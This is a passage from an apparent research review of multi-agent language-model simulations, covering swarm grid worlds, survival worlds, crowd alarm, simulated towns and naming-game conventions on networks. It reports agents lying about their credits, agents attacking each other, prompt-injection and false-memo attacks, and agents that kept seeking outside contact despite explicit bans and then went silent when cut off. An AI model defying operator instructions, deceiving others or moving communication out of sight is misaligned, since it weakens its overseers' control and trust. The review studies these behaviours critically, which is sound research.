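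Widening the agents' view from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 cells generally improved the scores for hunting, synchronizing, foraging and flocking. Widening it again to 7 by 7, which nearly doubles the number of visible cells, brought little further benefit and slightly lowered the score for transport. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a longer description makes it harder for a model to pick out what matters. Agents in the mathematical models don't have this difficulty, whatever the size of their neighbourhood.

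The best group size depended on the task. Sixteen agents were better than eight at pushing a simpler, square block because the task needs combined force. Foraging got worse as the group grew, probably because agents obstructed each other. Hunting went best and synchronizing went worst with 12 agents, but a peak or dip at one intermediate size is weak evidence that group size caused it.

Messages affected what agents did next more clearly than they affected the group's success. Ruan and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to predict each agent's action from its view and the messages it had received. They then scrambled one of these two sources and measured how much worse the predictions became. In several tasks, scrambling the messages worsened the predictions more than scrambling the view. But measures of message content, such as how often agents shared coordinates or how similar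 their messages were, correlated only weakly with the group's score. The correlation was much stronger for measures of physical behaviour, such as how efficiently agents moved or how often they acted jointly.

These findings are compatible, because a message to go north can send everyone north when the prey is in the south. However, neither shows what the messages caused. An agent's action may match a message because the sender and the recipient are both near the same food. The physical measures also overlap with the tasks, because agents that often push together will naturally do better at a task that consists of pushing together. Running the same tasks with messages switched off, or scrambled as in Singh's experiment, would test the messages' effect more directly.

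The runs also went wrong in recognisable ways:

- **Traffic jams.** Agents crowded into a small area and blocked each other's way to the food or the nest. This was common with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- **Isolated subgroups.** Some Gemini 2.0 Flash agents formed a cluster that interacted within itself but passed nothing useful to the rest.
- **Forgotten locations.** The program kept only an agent's last five observations, so an agent that spent longer than that away from the nest had to search for it again.
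- **Movement in one direction.** Claude 3.5 Haiku agents tended to head for one corner even when the prey was elsewhere.

These problems have different causes and would need different remedies. The agents forgot the nest because the program limited their memory, and a researcher could raise that limit. The drift towards a corner looks like an intrinsic bias, since all the agents were copies of one model. The isolated clusters resemble the ring in which Hirota and colleagues found that neighbours agreed but the group as a whole did not.

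All thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do much better, and the one-way lanes that Wang's more recent agents formed are some evidence of this. But an agent can help form a lane just by avoiding the agent in front of it, whereas moving a heavy block requires several agents to choose the same side and push at the same time. SwarmBench is more useful for learning how such groups can fail than for estimating how often current models would.

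### Food, sharing and attack

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape, from 1996, is a classic grid world in which simple agents compete for sugar. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a similar world of 30 by 30 cells and used language models to control the agents. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still. An agent with 150 units could use them to create another, and an agent that reached zero died. Agents could also give energy away, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but set no goal.

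The agents could see a 5 by 5 square and send messages within a 7 by 7 square, so about half of the cells their messages reached were out of sight. In the runs with several models, Masumori and Ikegami capped the population at 60. If 60 agents had been spread out evenly, each would have had one or two others in view and about three within message range.

When agents foraged alone, every model gathered two to three times as much energy if the program presented the view as a list of coordinates instead of a map drawn in text characters. A poor score in a grid world may therefore reflect trouble reading the map rather than trouble planning or cooperating.

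Over 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared a great deal and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared less when they attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and kept trying to reproduce. In a world with two rich patches of food, agents in the same part of the map sometimes all moved in the same direction. Masumori and Ikegami measured this with

$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_i \mathbf{u}_i\right|$$

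where $\mathbf{u}_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction agent $i$ is moving. The value is 1 if all $N$ agents move the same way and 0 if their directions cancel out. It rose above 0.8 at times among GPT-4.1-mini agents, then fell once they had plenty of energy.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret these episodes as the formation of distinct social groups, but there are simpler explanations. Hungry agents on the same side of a patch will all walk towards the food, even if they ignore each other. The alignment faded when the agents were well fed, which fits this explanation. Small groups can also align by chance. If three agents each pick one of four directions at random, they will all pick the same one in one step out of 16 on average.

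The most striking results come from trials with only two agents. They started next to each other with no food anywhere and 20 units each, enough to stand still for 20 steps. In some trials, the prompt presented the situation as a game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked ("game") | Shared | Shared ("game") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
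| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per setting. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary prompt and in one of six with the game prompt. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence for a difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku is much stronger than the evidence for any difference between prompts.

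Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models survival-oriented habits, and that only larger models become aggressive. The table doesn't support a simple link with size, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The results also don't point to one general instinct. In another experiment, agents were told to fetch a treasure by crossing a lethal poison zone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of the two-agent trials, followed the instruction every time. GPT-4o followed it in only a third of the trials, compared with all of them when the path was safe.

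Instructions can also change what agents do when energy is short. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) told agents to maximize the whole group's energy, and some gave away their own to revive others, even when this shut the givers down.

### Alarm in a crowd

The spread of fear and warnings is a natural test of local influence, because an agent far from the danger can learn of it only from other agents. In Hyodo's fire example, the program delivered 88 messages by step seven, but Hyodo did not measure their effect.

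*How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) simulates a crowd that walks through continuous space instead of over grid cells, but whose members perceive only what is nearby. An agent sees others up to 8 metres away, unless a wall or a body is in the way, and hears screams up to 20 metres away. About every three seconds, the program describes these perceptions to a language model, along with the agent's personality, mood and recent memories. The model then chooses a new mood and an outward expression, such as a frightened face or a scream, which other agents may notice. An ordinary crowd simulator controls how the agents walk.

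Each time the language model outputs a new value for an agent's mood, a formula moves the mood only halfway to that value. If arousal starts at 0 and the model keeps outputting 0.8, arousal goes to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7. This slows the spread of fear, but no formula transfers fear from one agent to another.

In small, sparse crowds, alarm spread outwards from the few agents that were frightened at the start, reaching the nearest agents first. This is good evidence that agents influenced one another, provided that the others could not perceive the original danger themselves. Agents that were nervous by nature would have had no reason to become alarmed in that order.

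The average share of alarmed agents then settled at a level above zero. Durupinar compares the spread of alarm with models of epidemics, and the simplest one that behaves in this way lets people catch a disease again after they recover:

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta i(1-i) - \gamma i$$

Here $i$ is the share of agents that are alarmed, $\beta$ is the rate at which alarm spreads and $\gamma$ is the rate at which it fades. The share stops changing when $i = 1 - \gamma/\beta$, so if alarm spreads twice as fast as it fades, the share settles at half. A steady share could also mean that the same few nervous agents never calm down. Tracking individual agents would distinguish these two explanations, because in the epidemic model the alarm keeps moving to different agents.

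The mix of personalities determined whether an ambiguous alarm grew into panic, and whether a provocation frightened or infuriated the agents. As in Granovetter's model of riots, two crowds facing the same event can end up in opposite states. The language models also differed in how strongly they responded to an agent's assigned personality, which affected whether alarm spread at all. A prediction about one crowd may therefore not hold if its agents run on a different model.

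### Emergence World

Most of these experiments last for minutes or hours, but Emergence World ran for 15 days. It simulates a town with more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Akkil and colleagues all work at Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, so they were studying their own company's product.

The town held ten agents, each with a role such as engineer or conflict mediator. They had more than 120 tools for actions such as walking, talking, writing and paying each other, and many worked only in certain places. For example, agents could vote only at the town hall, where a proposal needed 70% of the votes to pass. An agent that ran out of energy died. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the software included tools for all three.

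The team set up five copies of the town that differed only in the language model. Four used a single model each and the fifth used a mixture. The team ran each version several times and reports that the overall outcome was consistent, but gives figures for only one run of each:

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Punches, thefts and arson | Voting | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 18 |
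| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate, with real opposition | 5 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | 237, rising fast and then levelling off | The most votes, evenly split | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose fast until the end | Few proposals, mostly approved | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few | None | 0 |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance in a single run, especially if the repeats looked similar. Akkil and colleagues point out that the results cannot be used to rank the companies' models, because the team mostly chose cheaper versions. Without figures from the repeated runs, nobody else can tell how much a Claude town or a Grok town varies from one run to the next.

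The team describes the Claude town's government as stable and deliberative, but also treats approval above 85% as a sign that voters approve proposals without much scrutiny. Ten copies of one model may agree because they share the same leanings, as De Nobili's agents did. The even split in the mixed town fits that explanation, although ill feeling between the agents could also have caused it.

The Claude town also had the most confirmed deceptions, with 18. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when the records showed that it still had some. But the Claude town had ten living agents for 15 days, so its rate was about 1.2 deceptions per day. The Grok town had four in at most four days, or at least one per day. By that measure, agents deceived others about equally often in the two towns.

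Akkil and colleagues argue that agents in the mixed town adopted the norms of those around them, an effect they call *normative drift*. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents went from no crimes to three, out of 8,168 actions.

The change among Grok agents is large, but it could have happened without a change of norms, because agents that suffer fewer attacks have less reason to hit back. The change among Claude agents is too small to support any conclusion, since a single agent committed all three crimes. The paper is also inconsistent about the neighbours who supposedly caused the drift. It attributes the Grok agents' restraint to a law-abiding majority, but elsewhere describes the Claude agents as surrounded by a violent majority. In fact, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The third committed three, so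 copies of the same model in the same town behaved very differently.

Emergence World is also less informative about local interaction than a grid, because agents could message distant agents and post on a public billboard, so an idea could reach the whole town at once. The team has released its prompts and logs, which other researchers could use to work out who was near whom before each crime. That would test normative drift better than comparing average rates.

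### The same towns with newer models

Emergence AI announced a second version in September 2026, which so far has been described mostly in the press. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the company ran eight towns of ten agents each. Seven towns each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek v4 Pro, and the eighth used a mixture. This time the researchers also attacked the towns by sending messages meant to trick agents into running harmful code, circulating a false official memo, and providing a tool for reading other agents' private diaries.

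The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the town that ran on Grok 4.3 died out on the fourth day, before the attacks began. In the other seven towns, agents recognised the harmful messages and warned each other, but some still opened the links or saved the contents in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried a link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. A warning can thus reach every agent without stopping the behaviour it warns about, and a simulation that counts only "informed" and "uninformed" agents would not show this.

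The false memo claimed that human lawmakers planned to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town. In every town, some agents acted on the claim before anyone had checked it. In the DeepSeek town, a few agents looked into it and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. Claude agents took two days to publish a correction.

The agents' first reactions may not have been a cascade, because all of them received the memo at the same time and could have reacted the same way without talking to each other. The continued circulation after the correction is better evidence of spread between agents.

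The Claude agents also decided together to contact people outside the simulation, and four real people replied. Inc. Russia reports that the agents kept pursuing this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When the researchers cut off contact, the agents took a collective vow of silence and the number of messages between them fell by about 81%. If the logs confirm this, the agents held to a shared goal against their operators' instructions. However, the account covers a single run of one town and comes from the company that ran it.

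### Do the agents need to behave like people?

Many researchers build such worlds to learn about human societies, but critics doubt that this works. In a 2025 review of simulations based on language models, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg argued that researchers rarely validate them properly and often settle for behaviour that looks believable. Li, Das and Shirado (2025) made a similar point in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* and added that they knew of no policymakers who had used such a simulation in practice.

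Li and colleagues then spent 16 months working with a university's emergency team on a simulation of a graduation ceremony, which grew to 13,000 agents. They began with situations that the team could check against real data, because its members took the results seriously only when they could verify the parts they cared about. The simulation later influenced volunteer training and evacuation procedures, though the researchers do not claim that it forecasts emergencies. A model that gets an ordinary ceremony right may still be wrong about a panic, and there is little real data on panics to check it against.

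Another difficulty is that language models' training data probably includes descriptions of these experiments, so a model that recognises Sugarscape or the prisoner's dilemma may reproduce the well-known result from memory. One way to check is to keep the familiar story but change the rules. For example, a researcher could describe a prisoner's dilemma but set the payoffs so that each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. An agent that still defected would be following the story rather than the payoffs.

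Durupinar notes, however, that agent societies can also be used to test the tendencies and limitations of the AI agents themselves. The agents in such a study don't need to behave like people. For example, a researcher can test whether a group of AI agents will pass on a false alarm even if the agents don't panic as a human crowd would. On this view, the difference between GPT-4o's behaviour and a hungry person's is not a flaw in the Sugarscape experiment.

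This answers the objection about human realism, but the simulation must still resemble the conditions in which the agents will work. Hyodo cautions that such measurements describe a model's behaviour within one simulator and one prompt. Another problem is that agents may take a simulated town for a game. If GPT-4o really does attack less when told that it is playing a game, such agents may act differently when the credits are real money. Researchers could measure this difference by giving the same agents the same choice in a grid world and in a realistic copy of the workplace where a company plans to use them.

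## Experiments on how conventions form and are overturned on networks

Agents in a grid world move, eat, fight and talk at the same time, so it is hard to work out why a group came to agree. In the naming game, their only task is to choose the same word as a partner. Researchers first ran the game with language-model agents in well-mixed populations, and in 2026 two teams ran it on networks.

### Agreement in well-mixed populations

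In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave groups of 24 agents a list of ten letters. At each step, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt described its last five encounters, including both players' choices. The prompt did not mention a wider group, so an agent had a reason to match its next partner but not to seek general agreement.

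The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter with all four models. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so by round 15, and groups of the older Llama 2 agents took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

Some letters became the convention more often than others. When the list included A, agents mostly chose it from the start, which is an intrinsic bias. Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no clear preference in their first choice from a list without A, yet their groups still settled on some letters more often than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

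They traced one case step by step, using Llama 3.1 and only the letters Q and M. With an empty memory, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from 50%. By its third choice, the figure was 56.3%. After playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, an agent chose M 84.8% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would give the same figure in both cases. A small bias toward M grows because agents then meet M more often and succeed with it more often.

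So a single agent does have the bias, but it appears only once the agent has a history to remember. A researcher could find it by giving one agent invented histories, without simulating a group.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers critics who argue that the models may have seen such games in their training data, and that it is trivial for an agent to pick the same word again in later rounds. The reply points out that having seen the games would not explain why agents settle on certain words. That seems right, because no description of the game would teach a model to prefer M to Q. Training data could still explain why the agents copy their partners so readily.

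### From live agents to lookup tables

Querying a language model for every choice becomes too slow with thousands of agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, got round this by querying each model once for every possible memory. With two words, an encounter has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can be in

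$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = 1365$$

different states. For each state, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. A simulated agent then looks up its memory in the table and draws a word at random with those probabilities. Simulations with these tables, called *policies*, closely matched simulations with live models.

The team extracted policies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 for eleven pairs of words, such as *she* and *he* or *young* and *old*. Most came from a benchmark for social stereotypes. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen an agent's first preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. Agents on all four models had nearly the same first preference between *her* and *his*, yet QwQ and Phi groups settled on *her* while GPT and Llama groups settled on *his*.

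Larger groups had more predictable outcomes. When GPT agents chose between *White* and *African*, the share of runs won by *African* rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and finally 100% as the population grew. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide the winner. In a very large one, luck averages out and the group follows

$$\frac{ds_c}{dt} = \sum_{a,b} s_a\, s_b\, T_{ab \to c} \; - \; s_c$$

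where $s_c$ is the share of agents with memory $c$, and $T_{ab \to c}$ is the probability that an agent with memory $a$ ends up with memory $c$ after meeting an agent with memory $b$. The equation contains no chance, so the same starting point always leads to the same word. The size at which one word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama agents initially preferred *straight* to *gay*, but the groups tended to settle on *gay* once they had six or more members.

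Large Llama populations never agreed on which word to use for two pairs, *young*/*old* and *more*/*less*. According to the equation, this happens with *more*/*less* because agreement on either word is unstable. If a few agents start to use the other word, their number grows.

### Do large groups agree less easily?

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about size. They showed one agent at a time a list of every other agent's opinion and asked it to choose between two options. Its probability of choosing the first option was close to $1/(1+e^{-2\beta m})$, the Ising formula without a bias, where $m$ is the group's average opinion and $\beta$, the *majority force*, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. For most models, $\beta$ fell as the group grew. They estimated that groups larger than about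 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo would not reach full agreement in a reasonable time. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000.

Their limit is the size $N$ at which $\beta$ falls to about $\frac{1}{2}\ln N$. At that value, an agent in a unanimous group departs from the majority with probability $1/(N+1)$, or about one agent per round across the group. Full agreement is therefore harder for a larger group to reach, even if its members follow the majority as strongly as before. At the limit for Llama 3, where $\beta$ is about 1.7, the formula still predicts that about 96% of agents will be on the same side. Flint and colleagues required only that 98% of recent encounters match, which a large group can achieve without being unanimous.

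The prompts probably matter more than the definitions. An agent in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment responded to a list that grew with the group, while an agent in the naming game considered at most five encounters. The models could count long lists about as well as short ones, so counting errors alone do not explain the weaker majority force.

The difficulty large groups have in uniting behind one option may also be a feature of older models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured the majority force for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the force stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the agents' intrinsic bias tended to shrink. Size alone may therefore not keep a large group of newer agents from uniting behind a bad option.

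Randomness in the agents' replies also affects how fast they agree. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) kept the classical game's word lists but let a small language model decide whether the hearer accepts a word. If $\pi$ is the probability of accepting a word already on the list and $\phi$ is the probability of accepting a new one, their theory predicts agreement when $3\pi - 2\phi > 1$. Raising the sampler temperature slowed agreement among 150 llama3.1:8b agents but sped it up among phi3:14b agents. At the lowest temperature, phi3 agents collected more than 30 words each and failed to agree within 175,000 steps.

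The condition is only a rough guide. At the highest temperature, phi3 had a $\pi$ of about 0.30 and a $\phi$ of about 0.04, which should have prevented agreement, but its groups agreed quickly. The wording of the prompt may explain some of the odd behaviour. The prompt listed the agent's words and asked whether to add the proposed one, so a literal answer would be to reject a word already on the list. De Nobili and colleagues did not test other wordings, which they acknowledge could change the figures.

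### Four networks

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, took the same policies and placed 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four kinds of network. The figures here are for 10,000 agents:

| Network | Neighbours per agent |
|---|---|
| Well-mixed | All 9,999 others |
| Hub-heavy | Between 4 and 100, average 8.6 |
| Nearly equal | Mostly 4 or 5, average 4.8 |
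| Four-neighbour | Exactly 4, linked at random |

In the main runs, the program picked a link at random, and the two agents it connected played one encounter. A round had as many encounters as there were agents. Each combination of model, word pair, network and population size had 1,000 runs, or 300 for the largest populations.

QwQ, GPT and Phi agents agreed fastest in the well-mixed population, followed by the hub-heavy network, the network where agents had nearly equal numbers of links, and the four-neighbour network. Depending on the word pair, QwQ agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree with four neighbours as in a well-mixed population. With 16 neighbours they took at most 1.8 times as long on any pair, and with 256 the difference was at most 5%. Llama agents did not follow this order. They agreed fastest in the well-mixed population on some word pairs and slowest there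 on others, and for the rest the network made no clear difference.

The network rarely changed which word won. Of the 44 combinations of four models and eleven word pairs, 42 always ended in agreement, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs on every network. In the other two of those 42, both with GPT-4o, the winner depended on the network. In well-mixed populations, *she* beat *he* in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with larger populations. On the four-neighbour network, *he* won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. Similarly, *tall* won at least 99.5% of well-mixed runs, while *short* won at least 94.5% of runs on the four-neighbour network. Chance cannot explain these reversals, because they became more reliable as the population grew.

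Only two of the 42 cases are involved, but no one could have identified them in advance from a GPT-4o agent's first choice or from a well-mixed group of such agents. Finding out which convention a networked group will adopt therefore requires testing the group on that network.

Hubs agreed with their partners slightly earlier than other agents did because they had more practice. By the time hubs reached a given success rate, they had typically had about eight times as many encounters as low-degree agents, which reached the same rate only a little later. Having more partners doesn't let a hub settle much sooner than the population around it.

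### Fixed neighbours and reshuffled neighbours

Unlike an agent in a well-mixed population, an agent with four neighbours has few partners and meets the same ones repeatedly. To separate these two effects, Passaro and colleagues redrew all the links before every encounter, so each agent kept its number of links but had no lasting neighbours. Hirota and colleagues also reshuffled links in their ring, but their agents then kept the new neighbours.

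Constant reshuffling makes the four-neighbour network equivalent to a well-mixed population, because every agent is then equally likely to meet every other. The equations show that this holds for any number of neighbours, as long as all agents have the same number. The long delays on the four-neighbour network and the two reversals therefore come from agents repeatedly meeting the same partners.

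On the hub-heavy network, reshuffling sped up agreement in 31 of the 42 combinations, left it unchanged in eight and slowed it in three. The median gain was 14%, but among the ten slowest combinations the time fell by 45%. Fixed neighbours help low-degree agents find a common word early on, but these local agreements later conflict and delay the rest of the population, much as patches do on a grid.

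For one pair of words, fixed neighbours did the reverse and made agreement possible. Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on *young* or *old* when well-mixed. On the nearly equal and four-neighbour networks, they agreed in every run at every size. With reshuffled links, they never did:

| *Young*/*old*, 1,000 agents | Runs that ended in agreement | Median rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0% | – |
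| Hub-heavy | 7% | 594 |
| Nearly equal | 100% | 108 |
| Four-neighbour | 100% | 64 |
| Nearly equal or four-neighbour, reshuffled | 0% | – |

One possible reason is that an agent that strays from the common word keeps meeting the same few neighbours, who may bring it back to that word before its choice spreads. In a well-mixed population, its next partner could be anyone, including other agents that are wavering. The effect was much weaker for *more*/*less*. With that pair, on the four-neighbour network, only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents reached agreement, and no runs with larger populations did.

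The agents' policies probably shape the effect of fixed neighbours, because the agents cannot tell their partners apart. An agent that has four neighbours and remembers five encounters remembers only about one meeting with each neighbour. If it could recognise its partners, it might use *young* with one and *old* with another, and succeed every time without a general convention. Deployed agents often know which agent they are dealing with.

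### Overturning a convention

A *committed minority* is a set of agents that always promote one option. Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced such agents after a well-mixed group had agreed on a word, and looked for the smallest number that would make everyone else switch. In earlier theoretical models, this tipping point was 10% to 40% of the population, and in an experiment with people it was 25%. With language-model agents, it ranged from 2% to 67%. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents.

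Much of this range depends on which word the group starts with. A group that has settled on the word its members tend to favour is harder to move than one that has settled on the alternative. Some Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favoured word abandoned it without any committed agents. For most models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time.

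Passaro and colleagues repeated the test on networks of 10,000 agents and varied where the committed agents sat. They defined the tipping point as the smallest share that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. The first column of figures gives the medians for the hub-heavy network, over all models, word pairs and starting words. The second is a calculation from the reported numbers of links:

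| Position of committed agents | Share of agents needed | Share of link ends they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | about 16% |
| Low-degree agents | 34.9% | about 16% |

An attacker who controlled the hubs would need about one sixth as many agents as one who chose agents at random. The last column suggests why. The top 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so together they hold about 16% of all link ends. The 35% of agents with the fewest links, mostly four each, hold about the same share. The outcome seems to depend on how many encounters involve a committed agent, regardless of which agents are committed. The match is rough because the medians combine very different cases, but it implies that hubs are dangerous mainly because they take part in more encounters. Controlling a deployed hub would probably give an attacker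 much less advantage if the hub could handle only as many messages as any other agent.

On the nearly equal network, the medians were closer together, at 6.4% for the best-connected agents, 12.8% for random ones and 15.4% for those with the fewest links. An attack through hubs never needed more agents than one through random agents.

For some Llama and QwQ conventions, though, the position of committed agents hardly mattered. With Llama, 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to displace the less favoured word in six pairs. Agreement on *her* or on *short* collapsed without any committed agents. For three pairs, including *husband*/*wife*, QwQ populations gave up their word only when at least 97.7% of agents were committed to the alternative, even if those agents included all the hubs. Such a convention is an intrinsic bias, and an attacker would find it easier to replace the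 model than to persuade the agents.

The network also changed the tipping point when committed agents sat at random positions:

| Model | Favoured word, four-neighbour | Favoured word, well-mixed | Other word, four-neighbour | Other word, well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
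| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

GPT and Phi conventions were easier to overturn on the four-neighbour network than in a well-mixed population, whichever word the population started with. QwQ conventions were easier to overturn on the network only when the population had settled on the less favoured word. In these cases, a test on a well-mixed population would have overstated the conventions' safety. Llama's favoured words were harder to overturn on the network.

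Scattered starting points probably explain the usual pattern, as in the threshold models. If 12% of agents are committed, about 7% of the others have at least two committed agents among their four neighbours. These agents hear the new word in at least half of their encounters and can switch while most of the population is still unaffected. Once they switch, their own neighbours hear the new word more often too. In a well-mixed population, no agent hears the new word more often than average for long.

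### Live agents with different memories

The policies cover only two words and five remembered encounters. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) queried a live model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for every choice. The agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten encounters. This setup meant using small networks of 16 agents, each with three neighbours. A run lasted 1,600 encounters, or 200 per agent on average. The researchers tested eight networks and ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times.

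They call four of the networks decentralized and the other four centralized, but none has a hub, because every agent has three neighbours. The real difference is that the "centralized" networks consist of tight clusters joined by a few bridges, so messages take more steps to cross them. This table gives the share of successful encounters in the last 50 steps, and the number of encounters before the count of letters in use settled near its final level:

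| Encounters remembered | Success, well-connected | Success, clustered | Settled after, well-connected | Settled after, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% | 419 | 926 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% | 482 | 284 |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% | 615 | 190 |

Agents with longer memories matched their partners less often on both kinds of network. An agent that remembers ten encounters still takes account of letters its neighbours have given up. On clustered networks, longer memory made the groups settle sooner, but into a stable disagreement with several letters in use. A researcher who measured only pairwise success might mistake a rate of 89% for near-agreement when the clusters had adopted different letters.

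Agents on the bridges between clusters did worst. If the cluster on one side uses C and the other uses F, a bridge agent that doesn't know which side its next partner is on will often choose the wrong letter. Longer memory made this worse, because the agent kept more evidence for both letters. Agents deep inside a cluster did better than average because their partners mostly used the same letter.

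To check whether this was specific to Gemini, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%. This suggests that the models use their memory in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence that groups of them would end up with the same convention. A small difference in how models respond to mixed histories was enough to move GPT groups towards *his* and Phi groups towards *her*.

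Both studies found that local agreement can hinder general agreement, even though one used thousands of simulated agents and the other a few live ones. Because memory affected the results, it is risky to apply Passaro and colleagues' figures to current agents, which can remember far more than five encounters. The models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, also date from 2024, and neither team tested a mixed population or a frontier model from 2026.

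### Why a four-neighbour network is not a grid

Each agent in Passaro and colleagues' four-neighbour network has as many neighbours as a cell on a square grid with von Neumann neighbourhoods, but its links lead to random agents. Among 10,000 agents, a typical pair is about eight steps apart, compared with an average of 50 steps on a wrapped grid of 100 by 100 cells. Grid cells that touch at a corner also share two neighbours, which is rare for a pair of agents on a random network.

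The distance between agents strongly affects how delays grow with population size. When the population rose from 1,000 to 100,000 on the random four-neighbour network, the median time for Llama agents to agree on *young* or *old* rose only from 64 to 79 rounds. In the classical naming game on a square grid, the same increase would raise the number of rounds about a hundredfold. If the agents favour one word, as language-model agents usually do, borders between patches should move steadily in its favour, and the rise might be closer to tenfold. Either way, the slowdown on a large grid could easily exceed the twelvefold slowdown on the random network.

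Committed agents would probably also behave differently on a grid. A grid has no hubs to capture, so their effect would depend on whether they form a block or are scattered. Neither team tested a square grid, but Passaro and colleagues have published their code and data, and testing one would require only a new list of links.

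## Experiments on herding and information cascades

In the naming game, agents copy each other because matching a partner earns points. Agents that pass on posts or trade assets aren't rewarded for matching, but they may still copy others, for instance because they treat others' choices as evidence. Experimental results differ on how readily language-model agents do this. On one simulated social network, agents passed on political posts once enough of their contacts had. In a trading experiment, agents hardly ever followed the crowd, even when doing so would have been profitable.

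### Sharing posts on a network

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a post. Every agent ran on mistral:7b, one of the small models on De Nobili's grid. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

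The prompt described the agent as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement. It contained the post, the number of followed accounts that supported it, such as 2 out of 10, and an instruction to answer "yes" or "no". It omitted the identities of those accounts and the agent's earlier decisions.

Each run began with a few randomly chosen agents, the *seeds*, that had already shared the post. Each time another of an agent's contacts shared it, the program asked that agent whether to share it too. An agent that declined could be asked again, but an agent that shared could not undo it. The run ended when a round produced no new sharers.

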